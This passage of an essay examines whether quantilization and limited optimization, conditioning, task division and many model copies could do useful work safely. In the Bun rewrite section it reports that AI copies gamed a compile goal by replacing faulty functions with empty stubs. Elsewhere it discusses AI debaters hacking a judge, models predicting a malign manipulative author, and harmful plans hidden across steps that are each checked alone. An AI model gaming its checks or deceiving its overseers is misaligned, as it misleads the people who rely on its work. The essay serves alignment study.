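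The argument about pivotal acts doesn't depend on those predictions, but the argument about science depends partly on the same picture of shallow and deep thought. Yudkowsky said that when AI does something earlier than expected, this is partly evidence that the task needed less deep thinking than people supposed. That is reasonable for one task, but if AI did task after task earlier than expected, it would be harder to argue that the important ones need much deeper thought than a near-human system can supply.

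### Imitation or search

Byrnes makes the argument more general in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026). He considers an AI that runs an innovative company for years or invents a new scientific paradigm. Random actions would be astronomically unlikely to achieve either, so something has to explain how the AI finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

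One explanation is imitation, in which the system learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities this way, and that this is why they tend to be about as considerate as the people they imitate. The other explanation is *consequentialism*, by which he means that the system searches for actions that bring about a particular result, through planning or trial and error. Such a system can go far beyond human examples, but he expects it to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent this. For example, it could drug a person in pursuit of a goal as harmless as keeping her happy.

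A quantilizer gets its base distribution from imitation and its score from predicting consequences. If Byrnes is right, imitation takes the system only slightly past what people already do, and anything beyond that has to come from predicting consequences, which becomes dangerous as it gets stronger.

Humans invented language, science and industry without anyone giving them training data. Byrnes thinks that language models like those of 2026 would make no comparable progress if millions of them were sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore. He argues that a system has to decide which of its own ideas to keep in order to build on them. If it keeps whatever seems right, its mistakes accumulate and it gets worse. If it keeps ideas because of what they achieve, this selection replaces what it learned from people over the centuries.

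The same thing can happen to a quantilizer's guarantee. Suppose a system applies 10 bits of selection, and its designers use the results as the base distribution for a new system, which applies another 10. An action can then be up to about a million times more likely than it was at the start. After ten rounds the cap has grown by 100 bits and is too loose to give any useful assurance of safety, even though each round looked mild. The designers could avoid this by checking each new base distribution independently, but they could no longer assume it was safe simply because people once behaved that way.

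A reader of the essay objected that perfect imitators of humans would also imitate their ability to invent things. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but haven't learned the process of learning, at least not in a way that would carry over to an entirely new subject. This reply is about present models and doesn't rule out an imitator that could learn how people make discoveries, so a better base distribution may still be possible.

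Byrnes had earlier applied a similar argument to debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He argued that the debaters would either search over their own thoughts for ways to win, and probably think of hacking the judge, or be too weak to do anything pivotal. He later called this a false dichotomy, because a system might search hard for winning arguments while keeping to the spirit of the rules. He still thought the most straightforward training would more likely than not produce a destructive goal. The corrected argument implies that pivotal work requires search, but it does not settle whether people could make that search safe.

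In *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, Byrnes roughly estimated how much search had gone into language models. He cited research in which the original model could usually find, within about 1,000 tries, the answers that a model with further training on checkable problems found at once, which puts the contribution of that training at about 10 bits. He thought that learning to predict human text had contributed hundreds or thousands of bits, measured from a model with random settings. He accepted that developers could make some progress by cautiously adding a little search to imitation, but doubted that this would be enough for an AI that had to rethink whole fields over a century.

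He had also stopped saying that language models would plateau, because they could keep improving in many ways while remaining weaker than people in others. He said that if he had been forced to guess earlier, he would probably have been surprised by how much they could now do. He still expected them to struggle where new concepts build on other new concepts that are not in their training data.

This claim is narrower than the first premise requires. Byrnes allowed that a language model might come up with an important mathematical concept when existing knowledge led right up to it, but he doubted that it could then spend months building on the concept. If he is right, limited optimization might not be enough to found a new science but still be enough to find a drug or improve a battery. When his interviewer pressed him on what it would take to take over the world, perhaps the closest question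 to one about a pivotal act, he said that he didn't know.

### When the status quo is unlikely to go well

A task may need strong selection even if it takes no exceptional intelligence. Arbital describes a quantilizer that ranks outcomes by comparing them with what would happen if the system did nothing. If good long-run outcomes are very unlikely when the system does nothing, the quantilizer will tend to fall short of them, because it avoids making any unlikely outcome much more probable.

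Suppose the world has a one-in-10,000 chance of a good long-run future if nobody intervenes. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise this to at most 1%. If the initial chance is one in ten, a 0.1-quantilizer could in principle make a good future certain, with only 3.3 bits of selection. The same limit applies to a quantilizer that starts from human actions, where the initial chance is that of a good future under ordinary human behavior.

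The usefulness of limited optimization therefore depends on how well someone expects things to go without it. A person who thinks humanity has an even chance of a good outcome needs one bit. Yudkowsky, who expects disaster, would need far more even if the necessary plan were simple and the only obstacle were that people almost never carry out plans like it.

### Whether "not yet done" means rare

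The first premise is that if nobody has done something, success is rare. But people may have failed because few tried, or because they ran out of time or money. For example, the fact that a village of 200 people has never built a cathedral is very weak evidence about how good its masons are, and a thousand equally good masons might build one.

This difference matters a great deal for a limited optimizer. If a task needs more labor than people have given it, many copies of a system that works like a competent person might do it with hardly any selection.

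A record of failures is also weak evidence of extreme rarity. If N independent attempts have all failed, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/N. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million failures. Suppose 1,000 alignment researchers have each made ten serious attempts to solve the problem. Their 10,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of nearly three in 10,000, which would take only about 12 bits of selection. They are also compatible with a rate of zero, so the record alone can't settle how much selection the problem needs.

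Yudkowsky concedes in *AGI Ruin* that none of the problems he lists would be impossible for human science given 100 years and unlimited retries. If 1,000 researchers each tried one new idea a month for a century, they would make 1.2 million attempts. For the group to have a 95% chance of success, about one attempt in 400,000 would have to work. Finding one that works would take about 19 bits of selection, just inside the 20-bit margin. With 10,000 researchers, the same reasoning gives 22 bits, just outside it.

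The calculation probably overestimates today's researchers, because people would learn from a century of failures. An idea from the 99th year would draw on those failures, and a base distribution made from present-day work might contain nothing like it. In the retries Yudkowsky imagines, people could also run a dangerous AI, see it destroy everything and go back to try again, which would teach them things that no safe experiment could.

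He replies that nobody will have that many attempts. Because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He thinks that if all the leading developers held back, this would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. And because a failure with a sufficiently dangerous system could kill everyone, people have to succeed on their first critical try. He thinks the problem would be enormously difficult even with unlimited safe retries before the deadline, or with unlimited time before a single attempt.

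This reply works well for pivotal acts, where a failed attempt may be fatal, but less well for tasks where failure does little harm. A deadline limits the number of years, and running many copies of a system gets more work done each year. A million copies could each try a different proof, and the failures would waste little beyond computing time. Chemists can discard a candidate drug that doesn't work and test the next one.

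Extra attempts still don't improve the ratio of successes to hidden harm, but they help if people have failed mainly for lack of labor and each attempt is very safe. Alignment research may only partly meet these conditions. Copies could run many experiments on weak systems before a deadline, but Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous, where a failed experiment might kill everyone.

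## The case that near-human behavior is enough

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a task that no human has performed. Someone who thinks limited optimization is enough can reply that the tasks worth doing are easier than that, that a large workforce of fast copies makes up for how rarely a single attempt succeeds, or that a system can start from the work of exceptional people, who succeed more often. Each reply describes a way to get more successes without much more selection, and a designer could rely on several at once.

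### Useful work short of a pivotal act

In his 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo argued that AI would probably become strongly superhuman at understanding the world before it became strongly superhuman at seeking power. He expected the same of narrower work such as alignment research, because it needs less agency. He used "agency" to mean, roughly, large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods.

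Ngo thought that an AI as good at science as Einstein would be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He reasoned from how humans got their abilities. Evolution shaped people in harsh environments and in social groups that rewarded power-seeking, and it hardly shaped them for science. Training a neural network on mathematics or science, by contrast, pushes it much less toward seeking power. He imagined a system trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the data, yet lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer.

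Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He even thought that a system with the intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He worried more about a system at Einstein's level. He said that people who don't know what science and world takeover have in common will overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other. He also doubted that limits set in training would hold in use. He recalled a language model that was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (word fragments) and went on to handle about 4,000, and he would not have been surprised by a hundredfold increase.

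In the emails included in Shah and Yudkowsky, Ngo clarified that he meant any system without enough intelligence and agency to destroy the world, including general systems that only answer questions, and not just narrow AI. But he rejected the idea that such systems could save the world but not destroy it, because plenty of people would be willing to use them destructively.

Rohin Shah, summarizing the debate for the Alignment Newsletter, also argued that a restriction can be useful without working at every level of ability, as long as it raises the level at which a failure would kill everyone. For example, if a system only writes plans for people to carry out, a plan that caused extinction would have to be too complicated for those people to realize where it was leading. Shah thought there was a non-trivial chance that such measures would keep working until AI could help with a pivotal act.

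Shah expected AI systems' rules of thumb to get deeper gradually, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, there may be a period when systems are good enough to speed up research but too weak to fool the people checking it. Yudkowsky guessed that the period of roughly human-level AI would last less than five years.

He described asking for an AI that is weak enough to be safe but can still do alignment research as an extreme case of asking for "nonwet water". He thought the danger comes from the work itself, whatever method produces it. He also suspected that optimists imagine their system handing over recipes for nanotechnology factories when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is.

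This is a fair challenge to Ngo, who admitted that his intuitions about pivotal acts were not very specific. He expected such systems to first produce great wealth, many useful scientific advances and a world that took advanced AI much more seriously. None of these is a pivotal act, but they could make one less necessary. If they raised the chance of a good future from one in 10,000 to one in 100, guaranteeing one would take 6.6 fewer bits of selection.

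### Many actors instead of one

Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. But in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he argues that many institutions could achieve the same outcome by each doing part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any hardware that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several companies and states separately designed, built and installed the parts.

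He considers the process safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because a lab that planned a drastic act would frighten its rivals into trying to carry out their own first. Such a lab would also need staff willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive might worry about what else those people would do with a powerful AI.

A pivotal process could make the task much easier for a limited optimizer. Engineers already secure networks and design electronic devices, so a base distribution drawn from their work contains many successes. This helps only if the whole project can be divided into steps like these.

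Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening than destroying all GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader argued that software able to recognize rogue AI would have to be so complex that a rogue AI could hack it.

Critch asked readers to assume that the immune system would be enough, so his essay doesn't settle these objections. It shows how a project could avoid relying on one actor to seize control. But somebody still has to invent the detector, and having 50 countries install it doesn't make that easier.

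### Speed and numbers

A system that exactly imitates a competent researcher applies no selection, and it can run in many copies and faster than a human. A million copies of alignment researchers running at 100 times human speed would do 100 million researcher-years of work every year. If all the work could be done in parallel, they would match a century of work by 1,000 researchers in about nine hours. If each step depended on the one before, the same work would take a year.

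Whether running many copies avoids selection depends on how people use the work. Suppose a million copies each produce one proposal. People apply no selection if they use every proposal, but about 20 bits if they carry out only the best one. In both cases, the bound on total expected hidden harm is a million times the figure for one ordinary proposal, assuming the harms add up. But people get a million pieces of useful work in the first case and only one in the second. Large numbers of copies are therefore most helpful for tasks where every copy's work is used, such as checking each part of a large program, and least helpful for tasks that depend on a single brilliant idea.

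In *When to use quantilization*, Carey takes some comfort in the theoretical safety of imitation and suggests advancing projects that imitate human reasoning, such as brain emulation. He says their disadvantage is that they can basically produce only "speed-superintelligence, rather than quality-superintelligence". The first thinks like a person but much faster, while the second thinks better than any person. A copy of a physicist running 100 times as fast could take three years to solve a problem that would take her 300, but the extra speed wouldn't help with a problem she would never solve.

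A little selection could also improve quality. Carey says that quantilization beats imitation when hidden benefits have a ceiling and there is a "sweet-spot" of actions that are fairly common but substantially better than the average demonstration. Finding such actions may take only a few bits of selection. If the only better actions are very rare, imitation is the better choice.

All this assumes that the copies are accurate. In his early writing on mimicry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that humans and machines have very different abilities, so most realistic systems won't be able to match human performance exactly in any rich domain. A copy that is nearly right may be far less safe than the original. For example, a system that could copy a surgeon's incisions but not her stitches would be worse than one that copied neither. Christiano also considered teaching a system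 only the tasks that both it and its human teacher can do. This avoids training the system on tasks it can't do, but it also excludes tasks that only the teacher can do.

Developers might also build a dangerous planner before they can build a safe, accurate copy of a researcher, because an imitator has to reproduce habits that are irrelevant to the task, while a system that pursues a goal can ignore them. On the other hand, an imitator only has to predict what people do in the situations it encounters, and a planner may also have to predict how they would respond in many situations that never arise.

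Even accurate copies of one researcher would share her blind spots, so a million of them might fail in the same way. And if Byrnes is right that imitation doesn't capture how people learn, the copies could reproduce a researcher's working day without learning from it, so they might make far less progress in a century than she would.

### Asking for the work of exceptional people

Imitating an average person wastes what a model has learned about the best ones. A designer can try to use this knowledge by *conditioning* the model, which means giving it text that an exceptionally able and careful person would probably write, or that describes such a person, and having it continue the text.

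Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explain the mechanism by treating a language model as a predictor of what its training data would contain. The model takes the prompt as evidence that a certain text exists, infers what sort of world and author would most likely have produced it, and predicts what would come next. If the prompt described a researcher starting a project and then introduced the report from a year later, the model would have to predict the year's work in order to predict the report.

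Suppose that one author in 1,000 is exceptional, and that exceptional authors are 50 times as likely as others to write a particular opening. After seeing the opening, the model should put the chance that the author is exceptional at about 5%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise this to 71%. The clues have to be hard to fake, because anyone can write that they are brilliant.

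Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organization, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt. A user can condition a model on what a document appears to show, but not directly on whether its contents are true. Hubinger and colleagues suggest stronger clues, such as cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers, or the dates and web addresses of documents if developers include these in training.

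The case for safety rests on the view that articles written only by humans, even very unusual humans, are likely to be fairly safe. If so, conditioning might improve the ratio of successes to hidden harm, much as drawing on a better research team could. It would also avoid much of the computation, because the model could write a rare kind of document directly instead of producing a million drafts to find one.

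### When the model predicts an AI author

If a model is asked for something too good, it may predict that an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by an AI. They expect the same to happen with other kinds of work as AI systems improve and write more of the internet. In one of their tests, GPT-3.5 wrote an article on the future of AI that ended with a statement that an AI writer had written it, although fine-tuning may have made this more likely.

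In the worst case, the model predicts what a malign superintelligence would write to manipulate its readers. This can happen even if the training data contains no examples of such an AI, as long as the model assigns some probability to its existence. Let m be the probability the model assigns to there already being a malign AI that can and would fake whatever the user asks to see. Let h be the probability that people would produce the requested work. The chance that the predicted author is the malign AI is then about m/(m + h).

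For illustration, let m be one in a million. If people would produce the requested work one time in 1,000, the chance of a malign author is about 0.1%. If they would produce it one time in a million, the chance is 50%, and at one in a billion it is 99.9%. A designer who will accept a 0.1% chance of a malign author can ask only for work that people would produce at least about one time in 1,000, which is about 10 bits. Nobody knows what m is for a real model, and if it is higher, the limit is stricter.

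A malign AI that can satisfy any request survives every round of selection, while fewer human authors do as the request gets more demanding. This is the worst case that Taylor's bound allows.

Making many requests adds to the risk. If each has an independent chance r of drawing on a malign AI, the designer should expect one such case in about 1/r requests. The risk does not build up this way if the model already encodes whether such AIs are likely, since the requests would then tend to be safe or unsafe together.

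Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to make a human author more likely. The prompt could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or where a group of safety researchers has survived a nuclear war and can work for years without anyone building another AI. But such a prompt can't reduce the chance that a malign AI already exists and is faking the evidence. Training only on older data could reduce it, but the model would then lack recent knowledge.

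They conclude that careful conditioning might safely reach the best work that any conceivable group of humans could do, but nothing fully beyond it. They also advise against asking for more than a model can produce. A designer could list requests from most to least likely, measure the quality of the answers, and stop when quality stops improving, since further requests would add risk without benefit. Limited optimization could therefore produce work anywhere between the typical human level and the best conceivable one, and they think reducing the danger from AI depends on finding something useful enough in that range.

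For most of their analysis, Hubinger and colleagues assume that reading a model's output is always fatal if the model is predicting what a malign superintelligence would write. This seems too pessimistic for a model of roughly human ability, which could only guess what a superintelligence would write. They reply that nobody should trust a human researcher who was doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. That is a good reason to distrust the output, but reviewers might still catch the deception. It is also unclear how well the theory fits models further trained with human feedback, and Hubinger and colleagues were themselves unsure whether such models are best understood as predictors.

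### Whether more power always means less safety

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors, argues that anything that makes a model's output more powerful also moves that output away from the behavior people trusted. He starts with a model that predicts how a good person would carry out a task. A single sample from this model is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution.

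If the user asks for someone good and extremely capable, the model might play a biologist who invents something wonderful that also, unintentionally, makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn notes that giving humans more capabilities carries the same risk. If the user also takes the best of many samples, the model might play an implausibly brilliant biologist, or a real one having the best insight of her life. It might also play a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist.

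He concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model. He expects developers to get more ability by training larger models for longer, because sampling takes so much compute for the little selection it provides.

Jermyn is right that a rarer prompt weakens the guarantee, just as more samples do. His claim about actual danger is less certain. It is more convincing for biological technology than for proofs, because the ability people want from biological technology may also be what makes the result dangerous.

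One reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be a safer alternative to other kinds of system, not a way to make generative models safer. They were meant for cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. On this view, Jermyn compares quantilizing with the wrong alternative, because a user for whom one ordinary sample isn't enough might otherwise use a maximizer. The reader thought flaws in the training distribution mattered more than the trade-off between filtering and safety. If safety were solved, developers might also reduce the computation needed by training a second model on the filtered outputs.

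This argument defends quantilizers but leaves the question of capability open, because it applies only to tasks that need little filtering. To go further, another reader proposed that a user keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist while developers retrained the model on its own outputs, so that the work it produced in response gradually improved. No single request would call for the work of an implausibly brilliant person. The reader didn't know whether this would be safer.

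Jermyn answered that the trade-off between power and safety would remain, but that gradually retraining a model up from the level of an average person might prevent a sudden switch from imitating humans to imitating a deceptive AI. He didn't find this very comforting, because he thought gradual improvement could also lead to a very dangerous system. Still, he considered it better than asking directly for superhuman work.

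Hubinger and colleagues warn that training a model on AI-generated text makes it more likely to predict an AI author. Developers who retrained the model on such text to improve its biology would be teaching it that AI systems write good biology.

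## Can large results be built from ordinary steps?

People who agree on everything in a plan can still disagree about how much selection it needs, because the answer depends on whether they count bits per step or over the whole plan. Those who doubt limited optimization tend to ask how often anyone produces a comparable achievement, while those who trust it tend to look at the separate steps, most of which a competent person could have taken.

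Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and at each one a system chooses from the top 10% of what a competent person might do next. Each step uses about 3.3 bits of selection, and the whole plan uses 332, because a person acting normally would land in the top 10% at every step only once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Each step is far below the 20-bit safety margin used earlier, but the running total exceeds it at the seventh step.

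Working step by step also takes far less sampling. Sampling whole plans until one turned out this good would take about 10¹⁰⁰ draws, while taking the best of ten candidates at each step takes 1,000. The stepwise method works only if the system can tell a good step from a bad one before the plan is finished.

### When it is safe to count by steps

Designers can apply Taylor's theorem to each step separately if two conditions hold. First, all the hidden harm must come from individual steps, so that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step. Second, an ordinary next step must remain safe in every situation the earlier steps create.

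If an ordinary next step has an expected hidden cost of at most c in all those situations, the expected hidden cost of a quantilized step is at most c/q, and the total for n steps is at most nc/q. For 100 steps at q = 0.1, the bound is 1,000c, so if c is one in a billion, the bound is one in a million. Applying the theorem to the whole plan would instead give a bound of 10¹⁰⁰ times the plan's ordinary risk, which provides no assurance.

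The per-step bound gives little protection when the harm comes from the combination of steps. Suppose a charity's treasurer is dividing its savings into 20 deposits, and a system picks the bank for each one, scoring banks by interest rate. One small bank offers the best rate, and the treasurer would use it for about one deposit in ten. A 0.1-quantilizer uses it for all 20. Each choice is one she might have made, and the system makes it only ten times as likely. But if the bank fails, the charity loses all its savings. If her choices were independent, the system has raised the chance of all 20 deposits going to that bank by a factor of 10²⁰.

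A treasurer who could see the earlier deposits would probably stop using the bank after three or four. So the per-step count is more trustworthy if the base distribution describes what a person would do knowing everything that has happened so far than if each step goes to someone who sees only that step.

The right figure for a plan depends on how many of its steps have to go a particular way to cause the harm, so neither 3.3 bits nor 332 is right for every plan. At q = 0.1, harm that needs two particular choices can become 100 times as likely, and harm that needs six can become a million times as likely, if one choice doesn't change what people would do at another.

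The other condition can fail without any unlucky combination. Suppose a system controls a car's speed and, every minute, picks its next action from the fastest tenth of those a careful driver might take. After a few minutes the car may be going faster than the driver has ever driven, and her good record at normal speeds is no longer a guide to what is safe.

### Rare achievements from moderately good parts

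The same multiplication may explain why a few people achieve so much more than others. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some researchers published at least 50 times as much as others. People differ far less in how fast they run a mile or speak. The logarithm of the researchers' output roughly followed a normal distribution, as it would if output were the product of many factors.

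Shockley, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, treated a published paper as the result of clearing about eight hurdles, such as choosing a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result, and knowing when to stop and write it up. His model multiplies a researcher's abilities at each hurdle to get their output, so someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight will produce about 25 times as much, and someone who is 63% better will produce 50 times as much. *Product Design vs Research* (2016) compares clearing these hurdles to developing new products.

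If the model is right, people without rare abilities can together produce a rare achievement. Suppose one researcher in ten is 50% better than average at any given hurdle, and the abilities are independent. Only one in 100 million will be that much better at all eight, which amounts to 27 bits of selection. But a laboratory that could divide the work into eight jobs would need to try only about ten people for each, or 80 in total. This depends on the jobs separating cleanly, and recognizing a worthwhile result may require the understanding gained by doing the work.

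A product also falls to nearly zero if one of its factors does. Seven excellent abilities can't make up for having no sense of which problems matter. This would fit Yudkowsky's complaint about institutions that produce papers but little progress. A limited optimizer would have the same difficulty if its base distribution were weak at just one hurdle.

The evidence for the model is indirect, because publications are not the same as discoveries and other processes also produce very unequal output. Joo and colleagues analyzed 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people in research, sports, sales and other occupations, and linked the most unequal distributions to cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success easier. Schwartz, in *Research Productivity and Publication Output*, argues that intellectual traits, education, institutional support and available time don't help explain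 differences in scholarly output. If prolific researchers mostly benefit from early luck, a designer can't reproduce their success by making each part of a system a little better.

### Factored cognition

*Factored cognition* is the proposal to solve hard intellectual problems by dividing them into small tasks that a person or model can do. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans call a task self-contained if someone could do it without knowing about the larger problem. A person might help solve a hard physics problem without knowing that it was about physics.

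AI safety researchers became interested in this question because of a training scheme. It starts with an assistant that imitates a person. The person works with several copies of the assistant, and developers train a new assistant to imitate the whole group, then repeat the process. Supporters hope the group stays trustworthy because each copy still acts as a human assistant would.

This argument concerns individual steps, and readers of Goldhaber and Evans's account disagreed about it. One doubted that ordinary people are a safe starting point, since most of them might accidentally cause a disaster if given enormous power. Another compared the group to a bureaucracy. If every official just did their own job, an observer could follow the official paperwork to see what the organization was doing. But training, like office life, also rewards telling the boss what he wants to hear.

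Even if every member imitated a person, the group's behavior would be unfamiliar, because nobody has watched a million people each spend ten minutes on one fragment of a question. Evidence that one person is safe for ten minutes doesn't establish that the group would be safe.

Early experiments tested whether the method could solve problems at all. In 2018, Goldhaber and Evans had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on mathematical programming puzzles that would have taken one programmer 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each programmer had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone new. They started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four.

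One participant recalled spending his entire ten minutes reading a ten-page document. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the rest. The longest chain had 41 players, and a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end because nobody had time to find it. The experiment had no proper comparison group and the players had little practice, so although it shows that dividing up the work doesn't come easily, it doesn't show that skilled teams would fail.

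Ought (2020), the research organization behind these experiments, next tried dividing the checking of an argument instead of the work itself. One expert read a film review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, with supporting points and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Judges who hadn't read the review then assessed one step each, and the claim counted as true only if every step seemed valid.

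With settings chosen afterwards to avoid false acceptances, the judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. With other settings, only 60% of the claims they accepted were true, compared with about half of all the claims. The method could detect some bad arguments, but its accuracy depended heavily on how Ought combined the judges' answers.

Some of the errors are directly relevant to harm that arises from a combination of steps. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations used to support it, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to correct the mistake. Similarly, a dangerous plan might contain no single step that someone checking each one would reject.

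Early language models made too many mistakes to be reliable on problems with many steps. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems. On the simplest, it got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, these figures fell to 17% and 1.6%. Working in steps gave a bigger relative advantage on the harder problems, but those problems had more steps, and one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong.

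### Long tasks that people have divided successfully

Checking every step can stop such errors from accumulating. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading language models could solve it with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

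MAKER used a separate call to a small language model for each answer. The model received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. MAKER repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning.

Suppose a model answers each step repeatedly until one answer leads by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). A model that gives a wrong answer one time in 1,000 has about a one in 10⁴³⁵ chance of completing a million steps without voting. With a three-vote lead, each step goes wrong about one time in a billion, and the chance of completing them all is 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the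 number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes.

The flawless solution represents about 1,500 bits of selection compared with an unassisted chain of the model's answers. Each step needed only slightly more than a thousandth of a bit, because the model nearly always gave the right answer anyway. The result is a well-known solution to a children's puzzle, so a plan can require a very large total number of bits without being dangerous.

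The puzzle was unusually easy to divide. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and the positions of the disks gave the model everything else it needed. The steps were all alike, and each had one right answer, so MAKER could count identical votes. Most importantly, the model's most common answer was right. If only one answer in ten is right and most of the others make the same mistake, voting will choose that mistake. The system then needs a test that can recognize the right answer, and it is selecting for unusual answers instead of typical ones.

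Isolated steps also make it harder to recover from a mistake, since the model is given only the current position and not the moves that led to it. *LEAD* (2026), subtitled "Breaking the No-Recovery Bottleneck in Long-Horizon Reasoning", uses this method as a baseline and adds a second puzzle, in which two blocks of pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work into small steps could make AI safer, because developers can restrict what each model sees, audit its work and use weaker models. This would make it harder for any one model to scheme. But a model that sees only its own step also can't notice that the steps add up to something harmful.

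A much more useful example is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript applications. Until 2026, its developers wrote most of it in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year, and puts the cost of the AI at about $165,000.

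Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. In the full run, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The compiler, which turns code into a working program, reported about 16,000 errors, and Sumner had the copies divide them up as a list of jobs. The copies then worked through failures in Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

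The account comes from an employee of the company that sells the model, but outsiders can check part of it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which suggests that the new version was already running on its users' computers.

Translating one file, fixing one compiler error and reviewing one change are all familiar tasks for programmers. Together, these tasks produced something Sumner says his team would never have done by hand. As with many fast copies of a researcher, most of the gain came from the amount of work done, and the tests let him use nearly all of it.

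Even ordinary steps went wrong. Some copies that were told to get the code to compile replaced faulty functions with empty ones, which improved the score. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Copies also undid each other's unsaved work until he banned the commands responsible, which are normal for a programmer working alone but caused harm in a shared workspace.

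The finished version had 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did. One was a crash caused by two errors together. A copy had left a temporary number in the code that reduced how many file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, few enough for real projects to reach. The lower limit exposed an old counting error that the port had carried over from Zig. Two reviewers for every change and a million checks had not caught the problem. Developers could fix this bug after users encountered it, but the same weakness in checking would matter much more in a plan that could cause irreversible harm.

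### Insights and the choice of steps

A discovery has no guide like the strategy that came with the Hanoi puzzle or the old code that showed what every part of Bun's new version had to do. The mathematician Daniel Litt raises this objection in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. He asks whether models speed up research if they help someone find lemma 3.7 in a paper but don't help them come up with a good idea. He also says that models have not really solved problems that require creativity, though newer models may have made that claim outdated.

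An indivisible insight would be like a combination lock that gives no sign of progress until it opens. If a six-digit lock clicks whenever a digit is right, a thief needs at most 60 tries. If it stays silent until all six are right, she may need a million. The correct combination is equally rare in both cases, at about 20 bits, but only the clicking lock gives her feedback when she is partly right. Bun's tests gave this kind of feedback constantly. Some scientific ideas may be more like the silent lock, with no visible value until all their parts are in place.

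A plan can require 30 bits because it has 30 steps, each of which half of competent people would get right, or because it has one step that only one in a billion would. Dividing the work helps in the first case but not the second. A step that can't be divided still fits within the 20-bit margin if one competent proposal in 1,000 contains the key idea and that idea can be identified by testing, but not if only one in a billion does. So the two sides mostly disagree about how rare the hardest step is, which matters much more than the length of the plan.

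That step may be choosing how to divide the problem. Ought (2018) expected that reasoning about what to work on next would be critical to both the promise and the challenge of factored cognition. The relay supports this, since players did well when someone had already found a good next step and badly when they had to find one themselves.

But finding a good way to divide a task doesn't always take brilliance. The Hanoi strategy that Meyerson and colleagues supplied was the one language models most often suggested on their own. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had models propose ways to split a task in two and vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. Schoolchildren already learn how to break up a multiplication, though, so this is weak evidence about problems nobody knows how to divide. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important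 problems can't be divided this way, or would take too many resources to be practical.

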